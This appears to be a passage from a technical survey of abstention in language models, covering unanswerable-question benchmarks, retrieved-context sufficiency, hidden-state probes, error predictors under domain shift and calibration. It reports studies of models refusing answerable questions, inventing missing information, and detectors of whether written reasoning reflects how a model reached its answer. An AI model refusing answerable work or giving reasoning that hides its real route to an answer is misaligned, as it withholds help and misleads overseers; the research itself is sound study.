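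### Unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. The unanswerable questions include some with false premises, missing context or unclear intent, and others about recent events, matters of opinion or things nobody knows. The researchers made maths problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question, which might leave only "How many eggs are left?" Another language model judged whether each response counted as abstaining, and its judgements matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

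No model did well on every set of questions. Recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, ranged from nearly 100% on a set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall.

Training models to reason at length made them abstain less in tests by Kirichenko and colleagues. Two reasoning models had 24% lower recall, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from. Recall fell even on maths and science, where reasoning training improves accuracy. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. Giving one of them, s1.1, up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) for its reasoning instead of 512 raised its accuracy, but its recall stayed level on one set of maths problems and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1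 were mixed.

The researchers suspect the training rewards are responsible. A model rewarded only for correct final answers gets no reward for pointing out a missing number. They found some support for this in Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. For most kinds of question, recall improved in the earlier stages, then dropped after the stage that used such rewards.

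The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their intermediate text but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models' internal states can indicate that a problem is unsolvable even when the models don't abstain. Some of the failure may therefore occur at the final answer, and a system prompt describing when to abstain did raise recall without causing much unnecessary abstention.

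Newer models show similar patterns in narrower tests. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether models abstain when they should, using 6,069 images, each paired with an instruction for a robot. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest abstention rate, at 39%. Within the GPT 5.4 family, model size made little difference to the rate, and more reasoning effort lowered it.

Models differ widely in how readily they abstain on any input, so a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model recognises bad input. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), the abstention rates of eight current models ranged from 0% to 63% on multiple-choice questions that included the correct option, and removing that option raised the rate by only 5 percentage points on average. In *VB* (2026), a test about what is visible in an image, GPT-5 abstained on 78 of 300 items and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 14. Gemini still had the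 higher overall score, although the scoring gives partial credit for abstaining.

### Retrieved text without the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient for a question if there is an answer that is plausible given the information in the text. Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in. Text that says only that he lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

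This definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can apply it in use. But for the same reason, a passage with an outdated or false answer counts as sufficient, and a sufficiency check won't catch the resulting error.

The researchers applied the definition at scale by having a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, label each question-context pair. Its labels matched the human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 87% to 96%.

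Models abstained less when they were given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without it and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Part of this drop is appropriate because many passages contain the answer. But when the context was insufficient, models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially on questions that required combining several facts.

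The models also answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly despite insufficient context. Joren and colleagues think most of these answers came from the models' training. Others were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, or cases where the passage filled a gap in the model's knowledge. A system that refused to answer whenever the context was insufficient would withhold these correct answers.

The researchers therefore trained a simple statistical model to predict errors from two signals, the sufficiency label and the answering model's own estimate of how likely it was to be right. On HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, using both signals raised Gemini's accuracy by more than 5% compared with the self-estimate alone when Gemini answered about 70% of the questions. For a smaller model, Gemma 27B, adding the label gave no improvement on Musique, a harder set on which Gemma got only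 18% of the questions right.

Models can also abstain when the text does contain the answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 did so on 26% of tasks in the benchmark's main category, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5. Claude also abstained correctly on every task with contradictory sources, where many models relied on one source and ignored the other. That result may partly reflect a general tendency to abstain.

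### Signals inside the model

A model's internal states might signal a problem with the input that its answer leaves out. *Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The models answered questions about writing in photographs, documents and videos. Misreading "50 mph" as "60 mph", for example, could cause an accident.

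As a model writes an answer, each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The researchers averaged each layer's hidden states over the answer and trained a small classifier, or probe, on them to predict whether the answer was right. The probes from the five best layers then voted on whether to abstain. Another probe used attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on each part of the image.

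The probes predict errors, so one may trigger abstention because the writing is illegible or because the model misread a clear sign. The probe doesn't show whether a new photograph would help.

One of the simpler signals was consistency, which compares five sampled answers character by character. Another was a copy of the model retrained to judge whether an answer is correct. The table shows how often each signal led to the right decision, meaning that the system answered when the model was right and abstained when it was wrong. The figures average the published results for two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma3-12B, on four datasets:

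| Signal | Tested on the dataset used for training or tuning | Tested on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 74% | 61% |
| Retrained judge | 69% | 63% |
| Consistency of five answers | 68% | 68% |

The hidden-state probe was best on familiar data and worst on unfamiliar data. Consistency generalised best overall, probably because only its threshold depends on the tuning data. But 68% is a modest result, because the Qwen model got about 57% of the questions wrong, and a system that always abstained would have scored the same 57% with that model.

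Yao and colleagues report that the attention probe, when trained on the most varied collection, scored slightly higher than consistency on new datasets (67.5% to 66.3%). However, they didn't run this probe on videos with Gemma, and consistency did worst on videos. On the two image datasets where Gemma had results for both signals, consistency scored 75% and the probe 70%.

The researchers also trained probes on one dataset, HierText, and tested them on altered versions of it. They covered the text with white boxes, added noise to the images, or changed the questions to ask about text that wasn't in the image. In a fourth version, they put a phrase such as "I'm not sure" at the start of the model's answer. The probes made the right decision 82.5% of the time on average, compared with about 71% for the hidden-state probe on the original images.

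The higher score may come from the probe abstaining almost every time, rather than from strong generalisation to new kinds of damage. If a model can't see the writing, nearly all its answers are wrong, so abstaining is nearly always correct. The fourth version keeps the image and question the same, so it doesn't test bad input, and the probe may have responded to the added words.

Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, found a signal for insufficient text that carried over better. They gave a model a passage and a question and asked whether the passage contained enough information. They then took the hidden state h at the end of this prompt from one middle layer and computed

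d = (average h for sufficient passages) − (average h for insufficient passages)

s = d · h,

after scaling d to length 1. The system abstains when s is below a threshold. Labelled examples are needed only to compute the two averages.

The tests used four question sets in which exactly half the questions were unanswerable. For comparison, the researchers trained two other systems on the same judgment. One was a small network that edits the model's hidden states, and the other was LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. The table shows how often each system judged a passage correctly with Qwen2.5-7B:

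| Method | Same question set | Another question set |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed direction d | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| Trained editing network | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| LoRA | 91.2% | 68.9% |
| Asking the model, without training | 71.3% | 71.3% |

On a new dataset, both trained systems did worse than asking the model. Luo and colleagues think that training on labels makes a system learn features specific to one dataset. The fixed direction's score fell by only 2.3 points, and three other small models showed a similar pattern.

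The threshold is harder to transfer. On a new question set, the researchers used the median score of its unlabelled questions, which makes the system abstain on half of them. This worked only because half the questions were unanswerable. If just 10 of every 100 passages from a new source were insufficient, even a system with a perfect ranking would abstain on those 10 and on 40 sufficient ones, so 60% of its decisions would be right. A system that never abstained would be right 90% of the time. Setting a better threshold requires an estimate of how many inputs are inadequate, which would usually require labels from the new source.

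A further step, which gives the method its name, improves answers and decides whether to abstain in a single run of the model. The network that improves the answers does so by editing the model's hidden states, which interferes with the abstention signal. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the signal's AUROC on an unfamiliar dataset fell from 0.919 to 0.836. A correction trained to reconstruct the unedited states raised it to 0.888.

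With the 7-billion-parameter model, the complete system raised the share of questions handled correctly (either answered correctly or justifiably declined) from 62% to 85% on the RepLiQA question set. On the hardest set, the system sometimes did slightly worse than the unmodified model.

The AUROC figures come from inputs that the researchers made insufficient by replacing the relevant text with unrelated text. In a similar test, the direction already separated the two groups at layer 11, earlier than Luo and colleagues think a judgment of sufficiency could form, so it may have been detecting traces of the edit.

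### Missing evidence and the wording around it

Andrew (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs*, tested whether models react to missing evidence or to signs that someone has removed it. For each of 1,000 artificial clinical notes, a model had to decide whether the diagnosis came before, after or at the same time as the start of treatment, or abstain. Andrew trained one model, BioClinicalBERT, to abstain on notes with missing evidence. The other, Mistral Small 3.2, is a general language model that received only instructions.

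In the first test, every altered note contained a visible sign of the change. Some contained only a sentence saying the timing was undocumented, some had a marker in place of a phrase such as "prior to", and some were intact notes with an added final sentence saying the timing information had been omitted. Andrew counted an answer as unsafe if it differed from the correct answer for the original note. BioClinicalBERT gave one unsafe answer on 300 altered notes (0.3%), and Mistral gave unsafe answers on 8.6% of 2,000 altered notes.

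These low rates turned out to depend on the signs. In a second test, a language model deleted the evidence without leaving a notice, and as a control it also reworded notes while keeping the evidence. The table shows the share of notes that each model answered before and after a change:

| Change to the note | BioClinicalBERT | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of omission added, evidence still there | 100% → 3% | 59% → 0% |
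| Evidence removed without notice | 100% → 100% | 76% → 28% |
| Note reworded, evidence kept | 99% → 96% | 72% → 72% |

BioClinicalBERT had learned to respond to the notice. It abstained on notes that still contained the evidence and answered those that didn't. The second row covers only notes in which a check found no remaining clue to the timing. When notes with weaker clues are included, the model abstained on none of the 81, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 59%, leaving 33 unsafe answers (41%).

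Mistral did respond to missing evidence, and the third row shows that rewording alone wasn't the cause. Its unsafe-answer rate was about 13% on notes with no remaining clue but 42% on notes with weaker clues, where it kept answering as often as before. The 13% may be too low, because the same Mistral model edited the notes and checked that the timing was gone. That check selected notes in which this model couldn't find the timing.

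A prompt's wording can also cause a model to abstain when nothing is missing from the input. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models true-or-false logic questions with definite answers. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for 35% of the questions on average, and their accuracy fell from 79% to 59%. The same option had little effect on questions that already had four choices.

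Ling and colleagues attribute the abstentions to the extra option itself. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Cerulean", barely changed how often the models chose it. When the researchers removed the option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, the models answered about 66% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The models still tended to abstain on questions they were more likely to get wrong. The published figures imply that selective risk fell from 21% without the third option to about 9% with it. However, roughly two in three of the withheld answers would have been right. One model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty, so it had evidently used the third option to abstain.

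A test of whether a model detects bad input has to remove the evidence while leaving the rest of the prompt alone, and separately change the wording while keeping the evidence. It also needs unanswerable questions. Ling and colleagues included questions whose premises left the answer open, and the models chose "Unknown" far more often for these than for the others. Moving the "Unknown" option changed the abstention rate by at most 4.1 points. In three repeats, the models abstained every time on 66% of the affected questions, compared with about 8% expected by chance, so random variation doesn't explain the effect.

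A model's own explanation can't replace these controls. Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had abstained because they couldn't solve the question or because it was unanswerable. The models chose "unanswerable" in 95% to 100% of cases, although every question had an answer. A system that relied on this explanation would ask users for better input when their input was fine.

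## Do error predictors for language models carry over to new tasks?

An error predictor learns from past answers that someone has marked as right or wrong. Developers usually have such answers for only a few tasks, but users can ask about anything. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) tested an error predictor on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions. The question-answering model, a version of BERT, was trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which each answer is a phrase from the paragraph. Each test combined 4,000 new SQuAD questions with 4,000 from one of five other sets. The model got 81% of the SQuAD questions right but only 18% to 48% of the others, depending on the set.

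The error predictor was a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. It used seven numbers: the model's five highest probabilities, the length of its answer and the length of the passage. The researchers trained it on SQuAD questions and on questions from one unfamiliar set, which was never the set in the test. Kamath (2020), in *Selective Prediction Under Domain Shift for Question Answering*, the master's thesis based on this work, reports these averages over all 20 pairs of training and test sets:

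| Signal | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Top probability, with the unfamiliar set added to the model's own training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD and the unfamiliar set | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The model was right on about 60% of the mixed questions, so even with a perfect ranking it could answer only 75% of them (0.60/0.80) at 80% accuracy. Most of the 7.8-point gain over top probability, 5.4 points, required no training on unfamiliar questions. The other 2.4 points came from more varied data rather than more data, because both error predictors had the same number of training examples.

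These coverages use the best threshold for each test set, found in hindsight, so they don't show that a threshold chosen in advance would have kept accuracy at 80%.

### Why one unfamiliar source helped with another

When the model gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the unfamiliar sets. A threshold on top probability applies the same cutoff to both, so it accepts too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions. An error predictor trained with examples of the model's mistakes on one unfamiliar set can learn that the same probability means a lower chance of being right when a question doesn't look like SQuAD.

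The error predictor used passage length as one clue. SQuAD passages average 137 tokens, compared with 599 to 784 in three of the other datasets. Without passage length, the predictor's coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. Kamath says length matters because longer passages contain more phrases that the model could wrongly pick, and because length differs greatly between sources. The second reason would mean that length partly identifies the source, much as image quality partly identified the clinic in the earlier example.

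The error predictor beat top probability for every pair of sets, but some pairs worked much better than others. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web search snippets as passages, helped each other most. NewsQA, which uses news articles, also helped with both. No other set helped much with HotpotQA, and Kamath thinks this is probably because its questions, unusually, require combining facts from two paragraphs.

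Almost all the benefit came from comparing questions across sources. When a test set contained only SQuAD questions or only unfamiliar ones, and the training data changed to match, the error predictor was barely better than top probability at ranking errors. A search engine that receives all kinds of questions could therefore benefit from the predictor, but a company that moves its model entirely to a new kind of question would gain little.

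Labelled questions from the new source were more useful for training the question-answering model than for training an error predictor. Adding them to the model's training data and using its top probability as the confidence score gave an AURC of 16.4%, compared with 17.9% for an error predictor trained on the same questions.

Kamath examined 100 confident "errors" made on TriviaQA by a predictor trained with NewsQA, and judged 62% of them to be acceptable answers that differed from the official one. The predictor was poor at recognising unanswerable questions. On a version of SQuAD that includes them, it scored 54.0%, compared with 48.9% for a rule that treats every question the same way.

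### From school mathematics to olympiad problems

Kamath's predictor relied on the model's final probabilities. Newer ones often read its hidden states instead. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained a small two-layer probe to judge a mathematical solution while the model is still writing it. After t tokens, the probe estimates

Vₜ = P( final answer right | question and first t tokens ).

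To get training data, the researchers let the model finish each solution, check whether the final answer is right, and label every position in the solution with that result. In use, the system stops writing and abstains as soon as Vₜ drops below r, the value of an abstention on a scale where a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. At the end of a solution, this is Chow's rule with a refusal loss of d = 1 − r.

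Stopping early saves computation but can abandon a solution that would have recovered. Suppose stopping is worth r = 0.4 and, halfway through, the estimated chance that the solution will be right is 0.3. If the system could wait until it was clear whether the solution was right, it would get 1 in 30% of cases and 0.4 in the rest, or 0.58 on average. Davidov and colleagues include this "option value of waiting" in their analysis. They prove that, with perfect estimates, their rule does at least as well as a check at a fixed later point if poor solutions don't recover before then. If some do recover, the rule can still do better, provided it gains enough by stopping solutions that go wrong after that point.

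Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 88% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school problems, and 43% of those in OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Phi-3-mini solved 87% and 16%. When a probe trained on olympiad problems was used to refuse 90% of them, accuracy on the rest was 91% for Qwen and 64% for Phi-3. The best alternatives, which decided whether to refuse before the solution began or at a fixed point early in it, reached 75% and 34%.

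The researchers then tested each probe on the other dataset without retraining it. The probe trained on school problems closely matched the one trained on olympiad problems at every abstention rate. The gap was slightly larger in the opposite direction. The paper plots the gaps but doesn't give figures for them. In both directions, the transferred probe did better than all the alternatives.

This is good evidence that a probe can transfer between easy and hard mathematics. Davidov and colleagues suggest that the probe captures general properties of the hidden states that predict correctness, but this is still a conjecture. In both datasets, the same model solves mathematical problems step by step, so the experiment changed the difficulty more than the task. The probe might have learned signs of error specific to mathematics, such as a calculation that keeps changing direction. A test on legal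 questions or computer code could distinguish between these explanations. The hidden-state probes for questions about images, described in the previous section, transferred much less well.

### Features of uncertainty and features of error

Whether a probe transfers may depend on what information it uses from the hidden states. A model can be uncertain but right, or confident but wrong, so signs of uncertainty and error need not be the same. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for both kinds of sign in two models. These networks convert a hidden state into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, so that each is more likely to correspond to one recognisable concept.

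The researchers used about 7,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. They called an answer confident if its entropy was in the lowest quarter and uncertain if it was in the highest quarter. To find uncertainty features, they compared uncertain right answers with confident right ones, which keeps correctness the same. To find error features, they compared confident wrong answers with confident right ones, which keeps confidence the same. They then switched off selected features to see whether the model's answers changed. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

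| Features more active on | Number found | Effect of switching them off |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain answers only | 700 | The worst single feature lowered accuracy by 10.2 points |
| Wrong answers only | 255 | Average change of −0.03 points per feature tested |
| Both | 102 | Switching off 55 chosen features raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% |

The model evidently uses some of the uncertainty features, while the pure error features seem to accompany mistakes without causing them. An abstention signal only has to be present when the mistake occurs, whether or not it causes the mistake.

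Three of the features linked to both uncertainty and error, all from one middle layer, predicted whether Llama's answer was right with an AUROC of about 0.79. Using these features to decide when to abstain raised accuracy from 62% to 81%, with 53% of questions answered. Per 100 questions, that means about 43 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 47 refusals, including 19 on questions Llama would have answered correctly.

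Patel and colleagues report that the effects of switching features off carried over to two other multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and RACE. Abstention needs a different kind of transfer, in which the features still predict which answers are wrong. Switching off a feature can change the model's answers on a new dataset even if the feature doesn't predict errors there.

The boundary between the groups also depends on how confidence is defined. When the researchers split answers at the median entropy instead of leaving out the middle half, 90% of Llama's shared features stayed in their group, but only 7.5% of its pure error features did, and most of the rest became shared features. A probe that detects only uncertainty should miss confident errors on a new task, while one that also detects signs of error might catch some. This could explain why some probes transfer better than others,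 but the experiment didn't test it.

### The same ranking with a different threshold

A signal that still ranks errors well on a new task can fail because the old threshold is in the wrong place. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) isolates this problem using 12 versions of four open language models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered a factual question and then, in a new conversation containing the question and its own answer, had to choose between "True" and "False". The signal was the probability of "True", known as P(True).

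A P(True) of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of such answers are right. Moon therefore used labelled questions to fit a curve m that converts P(True) into an estimated chance of a right answer. The system answers when m(s) > t, where s is P(True) and t is the required chance. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, so

gain over always abstaining = coverage × (accuracy − t).

The curve m never decreases, so it can't put a lower P(True) above a higher one. Answering when m(s) > t is the same as answering when s is above some fixed value τ, and fitting m on another dataset changes only τ. With t = 0.75, the averages over the 12 versions were:

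| Labelled questions used to fit the curve | Test questions | Coverage | Gain | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both datasets | Both datasets | 17% | +0.012 | 82% |
| TriviaQA | PopQA | 29% | −0.066 | 52% |
| PopQA | TriviaQA | 11% | +0.015 | 89% |

(The last two accuracies are calculated from the average coverage and gain using the formula above.) PopQA has questions about both well-known and obscure subjects. The threshold fitted on TriviaQA let through far too many answers on PopQA, and the system would have scored better by never answering. A threshold fitted on PopQA was too strict for TriviaQA, so the system gave few answers, though they were more accurate than required.

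For example, suppose answers with a P(True) of 0.9 are right 80% of the time on TriviaQA and 50% of the time on PopQA. A threshold fitted on TriviaQA accepts these answers on both datasets, because 80% is above the required 75%. P(True) may still rank the PopQA answers usefully, but the threshold should be higher. Moon notes that the two datasets differ in topic, difficulty and popularity at once, so the experiment can't show which difference moved the threshold. He also designed this analysis after seeing the main results, which makes it exploratory.

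A correctly placed threshold has limits too. On the combined questions, a perfect signal would have gained 0.119 at t = 0.75, about ten times the gain from the threshold fitted on those same questions. Most of this gap comes from how the actual signal ranks the questions, which changing τ cannot fix.

P(True) differs from the confidence that a model states in words. When Moon asked for a percentage, three of the four released models gave 90% or more for between 84% and 99% of their answers, so a threshold on stated confidence could do little to separate those answers. Telling the models which threshold to apply didn't work either. In prompts that offered "I abstain" as a reply, raising the required chance of being correct from 50% to 90% lowered the average abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it.

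### Comparing systems that refuse different amounts

Accuracy among answered inputs can make a system look good simply because it refuses the difficult ones. Suppose two verifiers check the same 1,000 answers, of which 250 are wrong, and each decides which answers to pass:

| | Answers passed | Wrong among them | Wrong among its 490 highest-ranked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 490 | 49 (10%) | 49 (10%) |
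| Verifier B | 900 | 180 (20%) | 39 (8%) |

Verifier A seems twice as safe as B because it refuses more than half of the answers. If B used a stricter threshold and passed only 490 answers, it would have fewer errors than A. A coverage-matched comparison makes this adjustment for every system. The tester chooses a coverage, takes that share of the inputs from the top of each system's ranking, and compares the error rates. Kamath's table uses the same risk-coverage curve but fixes the accuracy and compares the coverage.

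*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that judges whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how the model actually reached its answer, rather than whether the answer is right. The system, also called SIFT, uses changes in the model's hidden states from step to step and from layer to layer. It reached 0.72 on the study's main robustness score, compared with 0.67 for the best existing detector trained once, but it abstained on 51% of the reasoning texts. When SIFT and a simple combination of detectors each had to judge 70% of the texts, they scored 0.64 and 0.62, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

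In a similar case from Moon's results, models that could reply "I abstain" had high accuracy mostly because they refused almost everything. At t = 0.5, they answered only 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right. Thresholding P(True) instead gave answers to 46% of the questions, of which 71% were right. Moon then took an equal number of questions from the top of the P(True) ranking and scored both selections on the same set of answers. The two selections did not clearly differ in accuracy, with 89% for P(True) and 85% for the models' own choice, and an interval for the difference that includes zero.

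Matching coverage tests the ranking and deliberately ignores each system's own threshold, which also matters to users. The P(True) rule gained 0.092 over always abstaining at t = 0.5, compared with 0.025 for the models' own decisions, because it had the models answer many more questions that they were likely enough to get right. A fair evaluation needs one comparison at equal coverage and another with each system's own threshold and a stated penalty for refusing.

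### When transfer works

Error predictors have transferred best between similar tasks, as between the two sets of web snippets and between the two sets of mathematical problems. It is less clear which similarities a predictor relies on, because Kamath's question sets differ in passage type, length and question style all at once.

Mohammad and colleagues changed one thing at a time, for instance by rewording or translating the reasoning without changing whether it was faithful. Translation was particularly damaging, lowering one existing detector's AUROC from 0.77 to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. A predictor can therefore fail when only the language changes.

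Detectors also do worse when a different language model writes the reasoning. Their AUROCs were 0.58 to 0.66 on another model in the same family, 0.54 to 0.62 on a different family of open models, and 0.52 to 0.60 on commercial models available only through an online interface. Training on three or four models raised the AUROC on unfamiliar models to 0.65 and narrowed the gap to familiar models from 0.18 to 0.14. This result and Kamath's 2.4-point gain from adding an unfamiliar source support training on varied data, but both gains are modest.

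Variety probably helps because a clue that works for only one source becomes less useful during training. Neither experiment shows that this is the reason, and Kamath's predictor may have worked partly by using passage length to detect unfamiliar sources. In that case, it would fail on a new source whose passages are as short as SQuAD's but whose questions are much harder.

Random variation can also look like a failure to transfer. Mohammad and colleagues measured how often a detector changed its verdict when a text changed but its faithfulness didn't. They predicted that shift would account for a rate of changed verdicts above 0.25, but it accounted for only 0.05 with one existing detector and 0.07 with SIFT. More than 80% of the instability came from differences between random runs. Combining four runs of a detector recovered most of SIFT's advantage at a lower cost. A developer who trains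 a predictor once and gets inconsistent verdicts on a new task should therefore repeat the test with several random seeds on the old task too, because the predictor may have been just as unstable there.

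## Does calibration done before deployment hold on new inputs?

Before deployment, developers often calibrate a system's confidence on labelled data so that, for example, about 90% of the answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right. Moon's threshold for factual questions let through too many errors on a new dataset because the relation between confidence and accuracy had changed. Even without a shift, most calibration methods barely change which inputs a system refuses.

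The usual measure of how well confidence matches accuracy is the expected calibration error (ECE). Software sorts the answers into bins by confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.95, of which 51 (85%) are right, and 40 with a confidence of 0.70, of which 22 (55%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12.

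Pooled data can hide miscalibration. If answers with a confidence of 0.85 are right 95% of the time at one clinic and 75% of the time at another of the same size, the pooled accuracy is 85% and the pooled ECE is zero, even though the ECE at each clinic is 0.10.

Temperature scaling, the most common correction, divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

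Developers fit T on held-out labelled data. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. With T = 2, the top probability for the photograph of the blocked vein, which had logits of 6, 2 and 1, falls from 0.976 to 0.82, but the classifier still wrongly answers "diabetic retinopathy".

### New values in the same order

Many calibration methods replace a signal s with φ(s), where φ is an increasing function. Then

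s(x₁) > s(x₂) exactly when φ(s(x₁)) > φ(s(x₂)),

so the inputs stay in the same order. A system that answers the top 80% answers the same inputs before and after calibration, and makes the same errors.

Calibration matters for a rule that uses a fixed probability threshold, such as Chow's. Suppose three inputs have confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and calibration squares them to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.36. A system that must refuse one input refuses the third both before and after calibration. But a system that answers only above 0.85 answers two inputs before calibration and one after it.

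A calibration function that is flat in places can make the ranking worse. Histogram binning gives every answer in a bin the same value, so the system has to choose at random among the tied inputs. Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning for abstention, and cite work by Le-Coz and colleagues in which both binning and per-class scaling lowered the error AUROC.

Temperature scaling is a special case because the top probability depends on all the logits. If Δⱼ is the gap between the largest logit and the logit of another class j, then

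top probability = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−Δⱼ/T)).

With two classes there is only one gap, so the input with the larger gap has the higher confidence at every T. With three or more, which input has the higher confidence can depend on T, as in the example from Liang and colleagues.

Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are very rare because two inputs tie only at isolated temperatures. That argument seems too strong, because a swap only requires the tie to lie somewhere between T = 1 and the fitted temperature. Experiments are therefore needed to show how often swaps happen. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, temperature scaling hardly changed the gap to a perfect ranking.

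Rabanser and Papernot tested three networks on CIFAR-100. For the smallest, averaging five separately trained copies gave a calibration error (ECE) of 0.019 and a ranking error (excess AURC) of 0.065. A summary on the website Papernotes lists their other figures for this network as 0.142 and 0.086 for plain top probability, and 0.008 and 0.085 after temperature scaling. If those figures are right, scaling produced the best-calibrated probabilities of the three methods, while averaging produced a clearly better ranking. The same pattern appeared when Gemma 3, a language model with 4 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice exam questions. However, Rabanser and Papernot cite a study of 523 ImageNet classifiers by Galil and colleagues (2023) in which temperature scaling sometimes improved the ranking slightly.

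A stricter kind of calibration, called multicalibration, could improve the ranking. It requires confidence to match accuracy within many groups of inputs as well as overall. If confidence doesn't match accuracy in some group, an error predictor that can recognise the group can estimate the model's errors better than the model's own confidence does. Rabanser and Papernot trained such predictors on the networks' features. On CIFAR-100, the predictors estimated errors substantially better than a single network's confidence did, with or without temperature scaling, but hardly better than an ensemble's confidence did.

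### Confidence that is only right on the old source

Temperature scaling fits a single number and does not update it when the inputs change. On a new source, scaled confidence can therefore mislead in the same way as Moon's fitted curve did.

Fisch and colleagues respond to this problem by training a separate network, called a selector, to refuse inputs for which the model's stated probability is unreliable. Their example is a model that uses a CT scan to estimate a patient's risk of lung cancer within six years. If the true risk is 30%, the answer "no cancer" will probably be right, but the doctor still needs to know the risk. An ordinary refusal rule may refuse this scan because the outcome is uncertain, whereas the selector should accept it if the 30% estimate can be trusted.

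Fisch and colleagues train the selector on artificially altered copies of the training data to prepare it for new sources. In tests on image classification and lung cancer risk that used other kinds of alteration, calibration error averaged over coverage levels was 18% to 25% lower than with simple rules such as selecting by confidence. They caution that the selector may not generalise to every new source, because its success depends on how well the artificial alterations prepare it for real changes in the data.

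### Intervals with a guarantee

Split conformal prediction uses held-out data to set a range of answers that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For a model that predicts a number, one version works as follows:

1. Divide the labelled data into a training set and a calibration set of n examples.
2. Train a model to predict a lower limit l(x) and an upper limit u(x) for each input.
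3. For each calibration example, compute the score sᵢ = max( l(xᵢ) − yᵢ, yᵢ − u(xᵢ) ). It is positive if the true value yᵢ lies outside the limits and negative if it lies between them.
4. Sort the scores and let Q be the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest, where α is the accepted share of misses and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
5. For a new input x, report the interval from l(x) − Q to u(x) + Q.

With 19 calibration examples and α = 0.1, Q is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.3, predicted limits of 1.0 and 2.0 become 0.7 and 2.3.

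The guarantee assumes that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 examples is equally likely. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. It has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the 18 lowest, in which case the interval contains the true value. The guarantee holds for any model, although a bad model will produce wide intervals. It is also an average over all inputs, so it doesn't bound the errors among the inputs that an abstaining system answers.

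If the new inputs come from another source, their scores may tend to be larger, and the guarantee no longer applies. Tibshirani and colleagues adapted the method to covariate shift in 2019, as Srivastava and Kassetty (2026) describe in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*. Their version weights each example by a density ratio,

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

which is the same kind of weight as the 0.4 and 1.6 given earlier to the images from clinics A and B. Each calibration score then has the share

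w(xᵢ) / ( Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x) ),

and Q(x) is the smallest score at which the shares, added up from the lowest score, reach 1 − α. With equal weights, this gives the ordinary Q.

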